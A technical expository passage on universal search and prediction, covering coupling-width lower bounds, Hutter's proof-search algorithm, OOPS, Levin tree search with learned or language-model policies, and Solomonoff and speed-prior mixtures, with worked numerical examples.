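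A candidate in Silva's model is a program template with blank fields, each of which can take d values. The search starts from a baseline that assigns a value to every field. A set of fields is coupled if changing only some of them never affects the score, but changing all of them at once can improve it. The coupling width, κ, is the size of the largest coupled set.

There are (d − 1)^κ assignments that change all κ fields. If m of them improve the score, every score can equal the baseline's until the search tries one of those m. In the worst case, a deterministic search must therefore try at least (d − 1)^κ − m + 1 assignments, and a randomised one needs on the order of (d − 1)^κ/m on average. In Silva's system, a field that holds an operation has 54 possible values, so if five operations are coupled and only one assignment improves the score, there are 53^5 candidates, or about 418 million.

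The number of attempts depends mainly on κ rather than on the number of unknown fields. Silva constructs programs with k unknown yes-or-no fields in which the score rises each time the next block of κ fields is correct. The best score-only search then needs 1 + (k/κ)·(2^κ − 1)/2 attempts on average. With 20 fields, this is 11 attempts if κ = 1, 63 if κ = 5, 1,024 if κ = 10, and about 524,000 if κ = 20, which is equivalent to guessing a 20-bit password.

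Silva also gives programs that behave exactly like passwords for a score-only search but are easy to decode from their output. Each program has k hidden fields, each either 0 or 1, and each of its k steps doubles a number and then subtracts the next field. Starting from 5 with the fields 1, 0, 1, the number becomes 9, then 18, then 35. Subtracting 35 from 5·2³ = 40 leaves 5, which is 101 in binary and so gives all three fields. But a candidate with the fields 1, 0, 0 outputs 36 and scores zero, even though two of its three fields are correct. Silva does the arithmetic modulo a large prime and picks the starting number so that no wrong candidate matches by accident. A score-only search needs (2^k + 1)/2 attempts on average, while a method that reads the first term needs only a few operations per field.

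This bound applies to Levin's search only if its programs run without input and the verifier compares their output with the sequence. In the version from the previous section, every program receives the instance, which here is the sequence itself. One program on the list performs the subtraction above, and its length hardly depends on k. For large k, universal search therefore finds the hidden choices much faster than the bound for score-only search allows.

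### The conservation law

Instead of searching longer, one can use knowledge about the problem to rewrite it so that fewer fields are coupled. Silva proves a limit on how much this can save. Let r be the number of bits needed to describe the rewriting, and let q be the number of candidates that a score-only search must still try in the worst case. K(s) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the sequence s, the length of the shortest program that generates it, and N is the number of terms. The law is then

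r + log q ≥ (log(d − 1)/log d)·K(s) − O(log N).

Each bit used to describe the rewriting can therefore at most halve the number of candidates left to try. For d = 54, the factor in front of K(s) is 0.995. Without rewriting, finding a sequence whose shortest program has 100 bits requires trying about 2^99.5 candidates, divided by a factor at most polynomial in N. As d grows, this number approaches the 2^l in Levin's upper bound, where l is the length of the shortest program.

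The law holds only under strict conditions. The score must record only whether a candidate reproduces the whole sequence, with no partial credit. Only one program may generate the sequence, and describing that program must take as many bits as picking one candidate from the whole search space. The template and the choice of registers (the storage cells that each operation uses) may add only O(log N) bits. The rewriting must be of polynomial size and preserve the scores and the coupling. The rewritten problem must have exactly one improving assignment, and Silva leaves open whether the law still holds when a rewriting creates more than one.

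Together, these conditions come close to describing a password, so the law is less informative about sequences for which a partly correct program scores points. Even the more general bound with κ is a worst case, and Silva notes that a score that rises gradually towards the solution makes the search easier. One usually can't work out κ in advance, because even deciding whether it is at least 1 is NP-hard.

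This preprint is dated 3 November 2026. Silva is its only author, and he used Claude to help develop and check the proofs. The bound with κ is the safer result because its proof is a short extension of the password argument, and because the bound reduces to a known one for a single improving assignment. The conservation law is new and has a much longer proof, so it would benefit more from independent checking.

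### Finding programs for 3,914 sequences

Silva also built a search engine, OMNIS, and gave it ten minutes per sequence on an ordinary Apple computer. The 3,914 test sequences came from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, variants of the Collatz problem, and cellular automata, which are rows of cells that update by a simple rule. A program counted as found only if it was shorter than the terms it reproduced and the engine correctly predicted a block of later terms it had not seen.

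OMNIS found programs for 2,383 of the 3,914 sequences, or 61%, but many of the sequences are identical. For example, the 256 simplest cellular automata produce only 35 different sequences. OMNIS solved 606 of the 2,095 distinct sequences, or 29%, which is a better measure of how much it can do.

Some of the programs OMNIS found are far too long for a blind search to find. For example, it found a 74.5-bit program for the centre column of Rule 30, a cellular automaton, which looks random. At a billion steps a second, 2^74.5 steps would take about 850,000 years. OMNIS avoids most of this work because Silva built knowledge about particular kinds of programs into its strategies. He also used Rule 30 while developing the engine, so this success is weaker evidence than one on a sequence he had never looked at.

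The running times do not confirm the exponential bound. The successful searches took between 10 and 600 seconds, a range of fewer than six doublings, while program lengths vary by 110 bits, so the times cannot show whether each additional bit doubles the cost. No search succeeded in the last 13 seconds before the time limit, and only six failures fall between the slowest successes and the limit. Silva considers this gap consistent with an exponential barrier, since a more gradual cost should have produced successes right up to the limit. But the engine's internal deadlines also affect the times, and he does not interpret the width of the gap.

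OMNIS includes a method called backward propagation, which starts from the output and traces backwards to work out how a program's operations could feed into one another. It then tests only the few candidates this leaves, instead of searching by score. The method runs in polynomial time but can find only the kinds of programs it can construct. Silva proves that when a program structure leaves enough of the connections between operations open, the method misses almost all the sequences the structure can produce.

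Other fast methods probably have the same weakness. Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Silva proves that if they do, every polynomial-time method fails on almost all sequences in some family, even though each sequence in the family has a short, fast program.

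## Ways of lowering the constant

Universal search is slow by a factor of 2^l because it divides its time among all programs until one prints a correct answer. If a machine had a proof that a program is correct and fast, it could give that program nearly all of its time.

### Searching for proofs

Hutter turned this idea into an algorithm for any well-defined problem, including problems whose answers nobody can check quickly. It takes an instance x and a program p* that specifies the problem but may be very slow. Three processes then run side by side:

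1. Process A, with 10% of the time, lists all proofs in a formal logical system, shortest first. If the last line of a proof states that some program p gives the same output as p* on every input and takes at most t(x) steps on input x, A adds p and its time bound t to a shared list.
2. Process B, with another 10%, computes the listed time bounds for the actual input x. It dovetails these computations, giving each pair of p and t the share 2^(-l(p)-l(t)) of its time, and keeps track of the program with the lowest bound so far.
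3. Process C, with the remaining 80%, runs the program that currently has the lowest bound for 1 step, then from the beginning for 2 steps, then 4, 8 and so on. Before each restart it switches to a better program if B has found one. When a program halts, C prints its output and stops everything.

The algorithm needs no verifier, because every program on the list comes with a proof. Hutter's theorem covers every program p that has a proof of its correctness and of its time bound t_p. On input x, the total time is at most

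5·t_p(x) + d_p·time(t_p, x) + c_p,

where time(t_p, x) is the number of steps needed to compute the bound itself. This holds even if nobody knows p or the proof.

The factor of 5 comes from process C. If t is the lowest bound, C succeeds no later than its run of between t and 2t steps, and all its runs up to and including that one add up to less than 4t steps. Since C gets 80% of the time, the total for all processes is less than 5t. Giving C a larger share can bring the factor close to 4 but increases d_p and c_p. Hutter's 2002 paper gives no way to go below 4. According to *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, Hutter told Schmidhuber privately that same year that the factor could be reduced to 1 + ε, for any positive ε.

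The exponential cost is now in the two constants:

d_p = 40·2^(l(p) + l(t_p))

c_p = 40·2^(l(proof) + 1)·O(l(proof)²)

There are fewer than 2^(L+1) proofs of up to L bits, and checking one takes about L² steps. Process A may have to check nearly all of them before it reaches the right one, which explains c_p. The exponential in d_p is the inverse of the share of its time that B spends computing the bound. The 40 is the product of a factor of 10, because A and B each have a tenth of the time, and a factor of up to 4, because C may be in the middle of a long run of a slower program when the bound arrives.

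For a 300-bit program with a 100-bit time bound and a 10,000-bit proof (about 1,250 characters of text), d_p is about 10^122 and c_p has more than 3,000 digits. Universal search would slow the same program by a factor of at most 2^302, or about 8·10^90. Hutter's algorithm therefore has the better guarantee only if the program runs for more than 10^2900 steps.

The term c_p does not depend on x, since process A does not use the input. If the same problem comes up repeatedly, A can keep its list, so only the first instance takes the extra time c_p. Hutter hopes that theorem provers better than blind enumeration would reduce the constants further. He also suggests, more speculatively, that "holographic" proofs, which can be checked very quickly, could reduce the constants to their logarithms. It is hard to see how faster checking alone would do this, because checking contributes only the factor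 L² in c_p, while the factor 2^(L+1) is the number of proofs to go through.

The theorem also covers matrix multiplication, where checking products slows universal search. If some program provably multiplies n × n matrices in d·n²·log n steps, Hutter's algorithm needs at most 5d·n²·log n steps plus the two extra terms. It checks one proof that covers all matrices instead of checking each product.

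On the other hand, it cannot use a program that has no correctness proof, even if all the program's answers are right, whereas universal search can because it checks the answers. It also has trouble with programs whose running time is hard to predict. One can use the running time itself as the bound and compute it by running the program and counting steps, but the factor is then 5 + d_p, which is again exponential in the program's length.

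### Functions without a fastest program

Without the restriction to provably correct programs, no theorem like Hutter's could hold for all problems. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some functions have no fastest program, even approximately. For any computable speed-up, such as from T steps to log T, there is a function for which every program can be replaced by another that achieves this speed-up on all but finitely many inputs. The new program can be replaced by a still faster one, and so on without end. As Hutter describes the theorem, the programs in such a sequence grow longer and longer, and no algorithm can generate the sequence.

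Hutter's algorithm, M, is itself a program for f, so by Blum's theorem there is a program q that needs at most log T steps where M needs T. If the logical system could prove that q computes f, q's running time would serve as a provable bound, and M would need at most (5 + d_q)·s + c_q steps on an input where q needs s. But M needs at least 2^s steps on that input, which exceeds this bound for all large s. The system therefore cannot prove that q is correct, and the same holds for any other program that is this much faster than M. Such programs don't contradict M's guarantee, which covers only programs with a proof of correctness.

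Search problems with a fast verifier do not need the restriction because, apart from the time spent checking answers, Levin's theorem already rules out an endless series of such speed-ups for them.

M consists of p* and a fixed amount of extra code, so if one starts from the shortest program provably equivalent to p*, M is nearly as short as possible and also nearly as fast as possible in Hutter's sense. In the first version of his paper, *An effective Procedure for Speeding up Algorithms* (2000), Hutter stated that M was itself provably equivalent to p*. Peter van Emde Boas pointed out that it cannot be, because a proof inside the logical system that M is correct would also prove that the system is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. Hutter's argument that M is correct therefore has to be made from outside the system, and M can never appear on its own list.

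### Reusing earlier solutions

Universal search makes no use of earlier solutions, even to very similar problems, because it fixes the shares at 2^(-l). The proof does not require these shares. If each program p gets a fraction P(p) of the time, and the fractions add up to at most 1, the same argument gives a bound of 4t/P(p) steps. Such a P is a prior, a judgement made before the search about how likely each program is to succeed. The search is fast if P(p) is large for a program that works.

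Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, or OOPS, uses solutions to earlier problems to increase P(p). It works through a sequence of tasks and stores each successful program in memory that later programs can read but not change. A later program can call a stored program or edit a copy of it. It can also change the probabilities of its own subsequent instructions, so the first part of a program can affect how the search chooses the rest.

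For each new task, OOPS spends half its time on programs that begin with the most recent solution and half on entirely new ones. It has to test the extended programs only on the new task. OOPS adds an instruction to a program only when execution needs one, and the most recent solution completes all the earlier tasks without needing more, so additions to it can't affect those tasks. If the aim is one program for all tasks, OOPS must test the entirely new programs on every task so far.

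Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, where moving n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. In a week on a 1.5 GHz personal computer, it did not get beyond three disks. He then had it start with an easier problem, writing n ones followed by n twos for a given n. The language had 73 instructions, five of them specific to the two problems. After about 0.3 days, OOPS found a recursive program that solves the easier problem for every n. About three days into the run, it found a ten-instruction program that solves Hanoi for any number of disks.

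The whole run, with up to 30 ones and twos and up to 30 disks, took four days and about 679 billion steps. The finished program used 33 billion of those steps to solve the 30-disk puzzle, which needs more than a billion moves.

The Hanoi program makes use of the earlier solution without calling it. Its first three instructions raise the probability of every instruction in that solution, including those for defining, calling and ending a procedure, which are useful for any recursive program. The complete ten-instruction program therefore had a probability of 9.3·10^-11. Without the increase, the seven instructions that solve the puzzle would have had a probability of 4.5·10^-14, which is lower by a factor of about 2,000, or 11 bits. Schmidhuber estimates that the search was roughly 1,000 times faster as a result, taking a few days instead of several years.

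Choosing the instructions well would have helped more than the training did. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* calculates that with a language of only seven suitable instructions, the solution would have had a probability of 1.2·10^-6, about 13,000 times higher than after training. Schmidhuber also supplied the instruction that raises the probabilities, and he chose a training problem that has a recursive solution. The five smaller cases that OOPS had already solved did not help it find the program that writes ones and twos. The experiment shows that reuse can work, but a single pair of problems is weak evidence of how often it will.

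If earlier solutions are no help, OOPS wastes the half of its time that it spends extending the latest one. Schmidhuber guarantees that it needs at most 8·t/P(p) steps, with one factor of 2 for this split, another for doubling the time limit, and a third for restoring the memory after each test. Doubling can multiply the steps by 4 if one counts as in the proof of Levin's bound, so a constant of 16 is safer. This slowdown does not grow with the number of stored programs, and storing a solution never lowers the probability of a program that could already run. Schmidhuber's earlier adaptive version of universal search raised the probability of each successful program and lowered that of all others, which could slow down the next search.

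Even with this guarantee, a badly chosen series of training tasks can take longer than the final task would have taken alone, and OOPS does not invent easier tasks for itself. The useful parts of stored programs also become harder to find as the number of programs grows.

Even when reuse works well, search time grows exponentially with the length of the missing code. Schmidhuber estimates that a computer with the mass of the Sun, working at the physical limits of computation, could find 200 missing bits in a minute if the completed program runs for 10^20 steps. A program with the same runtime but 300 missing bits would remain out of reach for centuries.

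### Choosing the prior

Search time is proportional to 1/P(p), so it doubles with each additional bit of −log P(p). *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) states as a theorem that if training lets a model compress a solution by Δ more bits, universal search guided by the model finds that solution 2^Δ times faster. The reduction in bits is the information that the solution shares with the training data, so training on unrelated material gives no speedup. This resembles the conservation law in *The program is still there*, where each bit used to rewrite a problem can at most halve the remaining candidates.

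Probabilities add up to at most 1, so a prior that favours some programs must disadvantage others. Splitting the time equally between a learned prior and the usual shares of 2^(-l) limits this harm, because the bound is then at most twice that of the better of the two. A search can also delay long programs, which saves time early on but postpones any solution that needs them.

In *Towards Practical Universal Search*, Schaul and Schmidhuber set the prior by hand. They keep the phases of universal search but give short codes to solvers that experts expect to work, and they no longer require the language to express every program. If the language contains only one program, that program can have a code of zero bits, which removes the slowdown but leaves nothing to search. The slowdown grows as the language can express more programs.

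One case study combined two existing satisfiability programs. The first uses local search and is fast on formulas that have a solution, but never halts on the others. The second is slower but can also prove that no solution exists. The code 11 stands for the slower program, and 01, 001, 0001 and so on stand for the local search with different random seeds, which are the starting values for its random choices. After rescaling, the slower program gets a third of the time, the first seed gets a third, and all other seeds share the remaining third.

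The test used 100 formulas with 250 variables, half of them unsatisfiable. The combination is, by construction, never more than three times slower than the better of the two programs. A factor of 3 is small enough for everyday use, but it comes from reducing the list of all programs to two.

The additional seeds can even make the search faster than a single run. Suppose a randomised program finishes in 1 second half the time and otherwise takes 1,000 seconds, so one run takes about 500 seconds on average. If the search gives the k-th seed a 2^(-k) share of the time, a lucky seed, meaning one that needs only 1 second, finishes after 2^k seconds. The first lucky seed is number k with probability 2^(-k), so each k from 1 to 10 adds one second to the average. With probability 1/1,024, none of the first ten seeds is lucky, and the search takes 2,000 seconds because the first seed needs 1,000 seconds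 and gets half the time. This adds about 2 seconds, which brings the average to about 12.

### Levin tree search

In many puzzles and planning problems, a solution is a sequence of moves. The possible sequences form a tree, with the starting position at its root and a branch for every available move. A policy assigns a probability to each move in each position. The probability of a path, written π, is the product of the probabilities of its moves. A neural network can learn such a policy from examples or practice.

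A search that always explores the most probable path first can miss a solution. If one branch leads to an endless corridor in which every position has a path probability of 1/2, the search never reaches a solution with a probability of 1/4. Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018) avoid this in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* by also taking depth into account, much as Levin's Kt takes running time into account. Their algorithm, Levin tree search, always expands the position with the lowest d/π, where d is the position's depth and π is its path probability. Expanding a position means visiting it and generating the positions one move further on.

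If a solution lies at depth d and its path has probability π, the search expands at most d/π + 1 positions before reaching it. Let c be the solution's value of d/π. Every position expanded before the solution has a value of at most c, so each endpoint of the explored tree has a depth of at most c times its path probability. Each position divides its probability among its children, so the endpoints' path probabilities add up to at most 1, as the Kraft inequality guarantees for program weights in universal search. The endpoints' depths therefore add up to at most c. Every explored position except the root lies on the path to some endpoint, so the number of these positions is also at most c, and the root accounts for the extra 1.

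Here is how the bound depends on the policy, if there are four possible moves in each position and the policy gives the right one the same probability every time:

| Probability of the right move | Solution of 20 moves | Solution of 100 moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (blind guessing) | 2.2·10^13 | 1.6·10^62 |
| 0.5 | 2.1·10^7 | 1.3·10^32 |
| 0.9 | 165 | 3.8·10^6 |
| 0.99 | 25 | 274 |

The bound is still exponential in the length of the solution, but a good policy brings the base close to 1. However, if the policy gives even one of the right moves a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.9, the bound is 900 times higher, and if it gives one a probability of zero, there is no bound.

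Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,000 computer-generated levels of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, using a neural network policy trained by reinforcement learning. They report that the algorithm was competitive with a leading general-purpose planner that uses heuristic search. The bound covers only the number of positions expanded in the search, not the computation used to train the network.

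*Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023) proves that if no position has more than A moves, the bound and the actual search effort differ by a factor of at most about (A − 1)·d, which is 60 for a 20-move solution with four moves per position. This factor is small compared with the range in the table, so one can train a policy for short searches by minimising the bound itself.

### Breaking a long path into short ones

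The work of a search multiplies with each step along a path, so recognising progress before the end can save a great deal of it. Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2024), in *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, illustrate this with a binary tree of depth 100 in which one of the 2^100 leaves is the solution. A clue marks 1,000 of the positions at depth 50, and the solution lies below one of them. A search that first finds all the clues and then explores below each one separately visits at most about 1,001·2^51 positions, or 2.3·10^18. Ordinary Levin tree search may need at least 2^99, or 6·10^29, because it cannot start afresh at a clue.

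√LTS (pronounced "root-LTS") in effect starts a Levin tree search at every position it visits. A second guide, the rerooter, gives each search a weight, and the algorithm divides its effort in proportion to the weights, so it dovetails searches instead of programs. If ordinary Levin tree search takes T steps, √LTS with q well-placed new starting points takes on the order of q·T^(1/q). For T = 10^12 and q = 4, this is 4,000, up to a constant. A path with a probability of about 10^-12 is split into four stretches of about 10^-3 each, and the numbers of steps for the stretches add up instead of multiplying.

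Misleading clues reduce the gain. Suppose there are q clues, each at most a levels below an earlier one, and the solution is equally likely to be anywhere within a levels below a clue. Orseau and colleagues prove that every search must visit at least (q + 1)·2^(a−1) positions on average, even if the locations of all the clues are known in advance. In the example with 1,000 clues, the 999 misleading ones make the search about 500 times longer than it would be with only the correct clue.

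The 2024 paper leaves open how to learn the weights. *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2026) takes up this question using information about the structure of the search problem. In its version of the bound, the search for each subtask is slowed by a factor of one over its share of the total weight, and the subtask that takes longest after this slowdown dominates. A rerooter must therefore give enough weight to the start of the hardest subtask without giving too much to positions that don't lead to a solution.

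### Language models as policies

A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text, so it can serve as a policy without special training. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) uses one this way. Each position in the tree is a partly written solution, and each move adds a step of reasoning. The 2018 bound holds for any tree, so it also limits how many partial solutions the search has to expand. This limit is useful in practice because each expansion requires querying the model, which takes a lot of compute.

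The bound depends on the single path with the lowest d/π, but a reasoning problem may have many acceptable solutions, each with a low probability. Sampling whole paths can then work better. LubyTS, a method from the 2018 paper, follows the policy at random and stops each run after 1, 2, 1, 4, 1, 2, 1, 8 steps and so on. If the solutions within depth d have total probability π⁺, the expected number of expansions is at most d + (d/π⁺)·(log(d/π⁺) + 6.1).

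Suppose a million solutions lie at depth 50, each with a probability of 10^-9. The bound for Levin tree search is 5·10^10 expansions. Together the solutions have a probability of 10^-3, so the bound for sampling is about 1.1 million. When there is only one solution, sampling is worse because it repeats paths it has already tried.

*The Value of a Prompt* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a language model whose answers a verifier can check. If a run succeeds within a budget of b steps with probability F(b), repeating runs with that budget until one succeeds takes at most b/F(b) steps on average. A restart schedule like the one above comes within a logarithmic factor of the smallest b/F(b), even when the best budget is unknown. If 1% of runs succeed within 1,000 steps, the expected total is at most 100,000 steps. A prompt that raises the success rate to 20% lowers this bound to 5,000 steps,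 a reduction by a factor of 20, or 4.3 bits.

The saving is hard to measure when success is very rare, because observing a single success may take exponentially many runs. *The Value of a Prompt* therefore also considers the smallest budget within which a fixed fraction of runs succeed, which takes a manageable number of samples to estimate.

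## Combining all predictors when no answer can be checked at once

Universal search stops when the verifier accepts an answer, but nothing can verify a predictor once and for all. If a program gives rain a 70% chance, neither a wet day nor a dry one proves it right, and it must make another forecast tomorrow. Even a program that has predicted well for years may start to predict badly. A method that draws on all predictors therefore has to combine them and keep running them forever.

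### The mixture bound

Suppose one new bit appears every day. Before each bit appears, a predictor ν gives one probability to 0 and another to 1. The product of the probabilities it gave to the bits that appeared is ν(x), its probability for the whole sequence x so far.

Log loss is a way of scoring this record. If a predictor gave probability p to the bit that appeared, its loss is −ln p nats, where ln is the natural logarithm. The loss is 0 if p was 1, 0.69 nats if p was 1/2 and 4.6 nats if p was 1/100. The logarithm turns products into sums, so the total loss on x is −ln ν(x).

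A mixture gives each predictor a weight in advance, with all weights adding up to at most 1. Its own probability for a sequence is the weighted sum of its members' probabilities:

ξ(x) = w₁·ν₁(x) + w₂·ν₂(x) + …

For any member ν with weight w, and any sequence x, two lines give the guarantee:

ξ(x) ≥ w·ν(x)

−ln ξ(x) ≤ −ln ν(x) + ln(1/w)

The first line holds because the other terms of the sum cannot be negative, and the second follows by taking logarithms. The mixture's total loss therefore exceeds that of any member by at most ln(1/w), however long the sequence is. Sterkenburg (2026) gives essentially this proof in *Solomonoff Induction*. The proof assumes nothing about where the data come from. Even an adversary may choose them, as Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) point out in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*.

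In a small example, predictor A gives both bits a probability of 1/2 every day and starts with a weight of 3/4. Predictor B always gives 1 a probability of 0.9 and starts with a weight of 1/4. The mixture therefore first gives 1 a probability of 0.6. If ten ones appear in a row, A loses 6.93 nats, B loses 1.05 and the mixture loses 2.43. The mixture is then 1.378 nats behind B, just under the limit of ln 4 = 1.386. B's weight has risen to 0.99, so the mixture gives the next 1 a probability of almost 0.9.

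B's weight rises because each new bit multiplies a member's weight by the probability that the member gave the bit, divided by the probability that the mixture gave it. If the mixture loses half a nat more than B on some day, the logarithm of B's weight rises by half a nat. B's weight can't exceed 1, so it can grow by a factor of at most 1/w, and the mixture's total loss can exceed B's by at most ln(1/w) nats.

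### Running time and prediction loss

Under length weighting, a 100-bit predictor has weight w = 2^(-100), so ln(1/w) is about 69 nats. A predictor would lose the same amount by giving a probability of 1/2 to each of 100 bits. Over a million predictions, 69 nats averages about 0.00007 nats per prediction.

The same weight costs far more in universal search:

| Weight w | Slowdown in universal search, 1/w | Extra log loss in a mixture, ln(1/w) |
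|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 3 | 1.1 nats |
| 2^(-10) | 1,024 | 6.9 nats |
| 2^(-30) | 1.1·10^9 | 21 nats |
| 2^(-100) | 1.3·10^30 | 69 nats |
| 2^(-300) | 2·10^90 | 208 nats |

Shortening a program by 20 bits makes universal search about a million times faster, but lowers the mixture's bound by only 14 nats.

The logarithm appears because a new bit of data can count against half of the predictors at once. Suppose there are 2^100 predictors, one for each string of 100 bits, and each predicts its own string with certainty. With equal weights, the mixture gives every bit a probability of 1/2, and each bit that appears eliminates half of the remaining predictors. After 100 bits, one predictor is left. In the password problem, by contrast, a failed check eliminates only one candidate.

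The mixture in this example loses exactly 100·ln 2 ≈ 69.3 nats more than the right predictor, and no other method can do better in the worst case. The probabilities any method gives the 2^100 strings add up to at most 1, so at least one string gets 2^(-100) or less.

The bound on log loss also limits the number of wrong guesses. Suppose some 100-bit program predicts every bit correctly and with certainty, and we guess whichever bit the mixture gives the higher probability. When we guess wrong, the mixture gave the actual bit a probability of at most 1/2, which adds at least 0.69 nats to the log loss. We therefore guess wrong at most 100 times. The bound does not limit when these mistakes happen, so the hundredth may follow a billion correct guesses.

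With noisy data, even the best predictor makes mistakes. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, assumes that the data come from a probability distribution that has weight w in the mixture. If the best predictor for this distribution makes L errors on average, the mixture predictor makes at most (√L + √(2·ln(1/w)))² on average. For L = 10,000 and w = 2^(-100), this bound is about 12,500. As L grows, the ratio of the bound to L approaches 1.

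None of this reduces the computation, because calculating ξ(x) generally requires running the members. This is feasible for a short list. Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, suggests averaging the forecasts of 1,000 commercial programs that predict the stock market. With equal weights, the average loses at most ln 1,000 = 6.9 nats more than the best program and takes about a thousand times as much computation. But running all 2^100 strings of 100 bits is as infeasible here as in universal search, and the mixture would require it for each prediction, not just once for each problem.

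Dovetailing does not solve this problem. Universal search can put off a slow program because a correct answer is still correct when it comes late. But a forecast is useless after the day it predicts, so the mixture can't be put off until every member has produced one, which some may never do.

### Solomonoff's mixture

Ray Solomonoff proposed a mixture of all programs in 1964. Its probability for a sequence x, written M(x), is the chance that a universal machine's output starts with x when coin tosses supply its program. Each program of l bits that prints x contributes 2^(-l). If a program of K bits generates the infinite sequence, the probabilities that M gives to wrong bits add up to at most K·ln 2 over all time, according to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011).

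A program's length can make this guarantee look weaker than it is. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that, up to a constant, M's loss exceeds a predictor's by at most the amount of information the predictor's code contains about the data. A long table of random numbers unrelated to the data makes the code longer but adds almost no such information. Their version of M can also read background information, such as a copy of the web, and the bound then includes only information that the background lacks.

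M has the best guarantee of any mixture in this section, but no computer can calculate it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the underlying argument in 1963. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by always choosing a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. The predictor then loses at least 0.69 nats every day. But another program can work out each bit in advance by running the predictor, so it predicts the sequence perfectly. Therefore no computable predictor can keep its total loss within a fixed amount of every other computable predictor's.

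The program that outperforms the predictor here needs only slightly more time than the predictor does. If that program is added to a mixture, the same construction produces another program that outperforms the enlarged mixture. Ebtekar and colleagues note that adding many such programs greatly increases the computation but never eliminates the gap in performance.

Running more and more programs for longer and longer gives approximations of M(x) that only rise towards the true value. But a prediction is the ratio of two such values, and Sterkenburg explains that its approximations can get worse before they get better, with no sign of when they are close. Any computable rule for stopping yields a computable predictor, to which Putnam's argument applies. Sterkenburg also doubts that "approximate M" is useful advice, because every computable predictor counts as an approximation of M for some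 choice of universal machine and time limits.

### Speed priors

Schmidhuber's speed prior is a computable alternative that gives less weight to slow programs. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* starts from the postulate that all the sequences that cannot be computed within t steps should together have a probability inversely proportional to t. Schmidhuber proposed this as a prior over possible universes, assuming that whatever computes ours has limited resources, but one can use it for prediction without accepting that assumption.

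The speed prior's probability for x is the chance that the following procedure prints x first:

1. Toss a coin until it lands heads. If this takes i tosses, set a limit of 2^i steps.
2. Run a universal machine. Whenever it needs another bit of its program, toss the coin to choose the bit, and halve the limit.
3. Stop when the machine reaches the limit.

A time limit twice as long is half as likely. Each program bit therefore halves the program's probability twice, once because a coin toss chooses the bit and once because the bit halves the time limit. A program that has l bits and needs t steps to print x contributes about 2^(-2l)/t to the probability of x.

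*Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) writes this prior as S_Fast and adds a variant, S_Kt, in which each program contributes 2^(-l)/t. By the mixture bound, S_Kt loses at most l·ln 2 + ln t nats on a sequence that a program of length l prints in t steps. The smallest such bound over all programs that print the sequence is Kt·ln 2, where Kt is Levin's complexity in bits. Universal search takes about 2^Kt steps to find the same sequence.

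Suppose a 100-bit program prints the first n bits of a sequence in n² steps. Over the first million bits, the upper bounds on loss are 69 nats for M, 97 for S_Kt and 166 for S_Fast. M's bound stays the same for longer sequences, while the other two grow with the logarithm of the running time, adding 4.6 nats each time the sequence becomes ten times longer.

Before 2016, the only loss bounds for the speed prior applied to data drawn from a prior like Schmidhuber's own. Filan and colleagues proved more general ones, along with the first bounds on how long the two priors take to compute. Here n is the number of bits:

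| | S_Fast | S_Kt |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on a sequence computable in polynomial time | O(log n) | O(log n) |
| Extra loss on random data from a source estimable in polynomial time | no useful bound known | at most 2D + 2√(L·D), with D = O(log n) |
| Time to approximate the prior on any string | exponential | doubly exponential |
| Time on a sequence computable in polynomial time | polynomial | exponential |

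In the first row, a correct prediction has zero loss. In the second, the loss on each bit lies between 0 and 1, and L is the expected total loss of the best predictor that knows the source. Since L is at most n, the extra loss is at most on the order of √(n·log n), so the extra loss per bit goes to zero as n grows. The constants hidden in O(log n) depend on the source. A source is estimable in polynomial time if some polynomial-time program computes the probability of every string to within a constant factor.

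The proof for random data fails for S_Fast because its weights count program length twice. Specifying a typical sequence of n coin tosses takes about n program bits. S_Kt gives such a sequence the correct probability, 2^(-n), up to a polynomial factor, but for S_Fast the proof guarantees only about 2^(-2n). The resulting bound on the extra loss is proportional to n, and any predictor satisfies a bound like that. Filan and colleagues suspect that S_Fast actually lacks the guarantee.

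### The time needed to compute a speed prior

For both priors, Filan and colleagues run all programs in phases, as in universal search, and add up the contributions of those that print x. They stop when the programs not yet counted can't change the total by more than a chosen percentage.

For S_Fast, the probability not yet counted after k phases is at most 2^(-k). S_Fast gives every n-bit string a probability of at least about 2^(-2n), so roughly 2n phases are enough to estimate it. For n = 20, this takes about 2^40 steps, or 10^12, ignoring polynomial factors.

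S_Kt gives much more weight to long programs. There may be as many as 2^(k+1) programs of k + 1 bits, each contributing 2^(-k-1) divided by a running time that can be as short as k + 1 steps. Together these could contribute 1/(k + 1), so the possible error shrinks only in proportion to 1/k. The method then needs about 2^n phases, each twice as long as the one before. For n = 20, the number of steps has more than 300,000 digits. S_Kt has the better guarantee for random data, but it takes far more steps to compute, at least by this method.

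No polynomial-time program can closely approximate either prior on all strings, and the proof resembles Putnam's argument. If a program could do this for S_Kt, we could use it to build a sequence in which each bit is the one to which the approximation gives the lower probability. This sequence would be computable in polynomial time, so a predictor based on the approximation should make only O(log n) errors on the first n bits. But the sequence is built so that the predictor gets all n wrong, which is a contradiction. A similar argument applies to S_Fast.

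S_Fast takes polynomial time on easily computed sequences, but the polynomial includes a large constant. If a program of l bits prints the sequence, the proof gives a running time proportional to 2^(2l). For a 100-bit program, this factor is about 10^60, the square of the slowdown in universal search. The running time therefore still grows exponentially with program length, although the extra loss grows only linearly.

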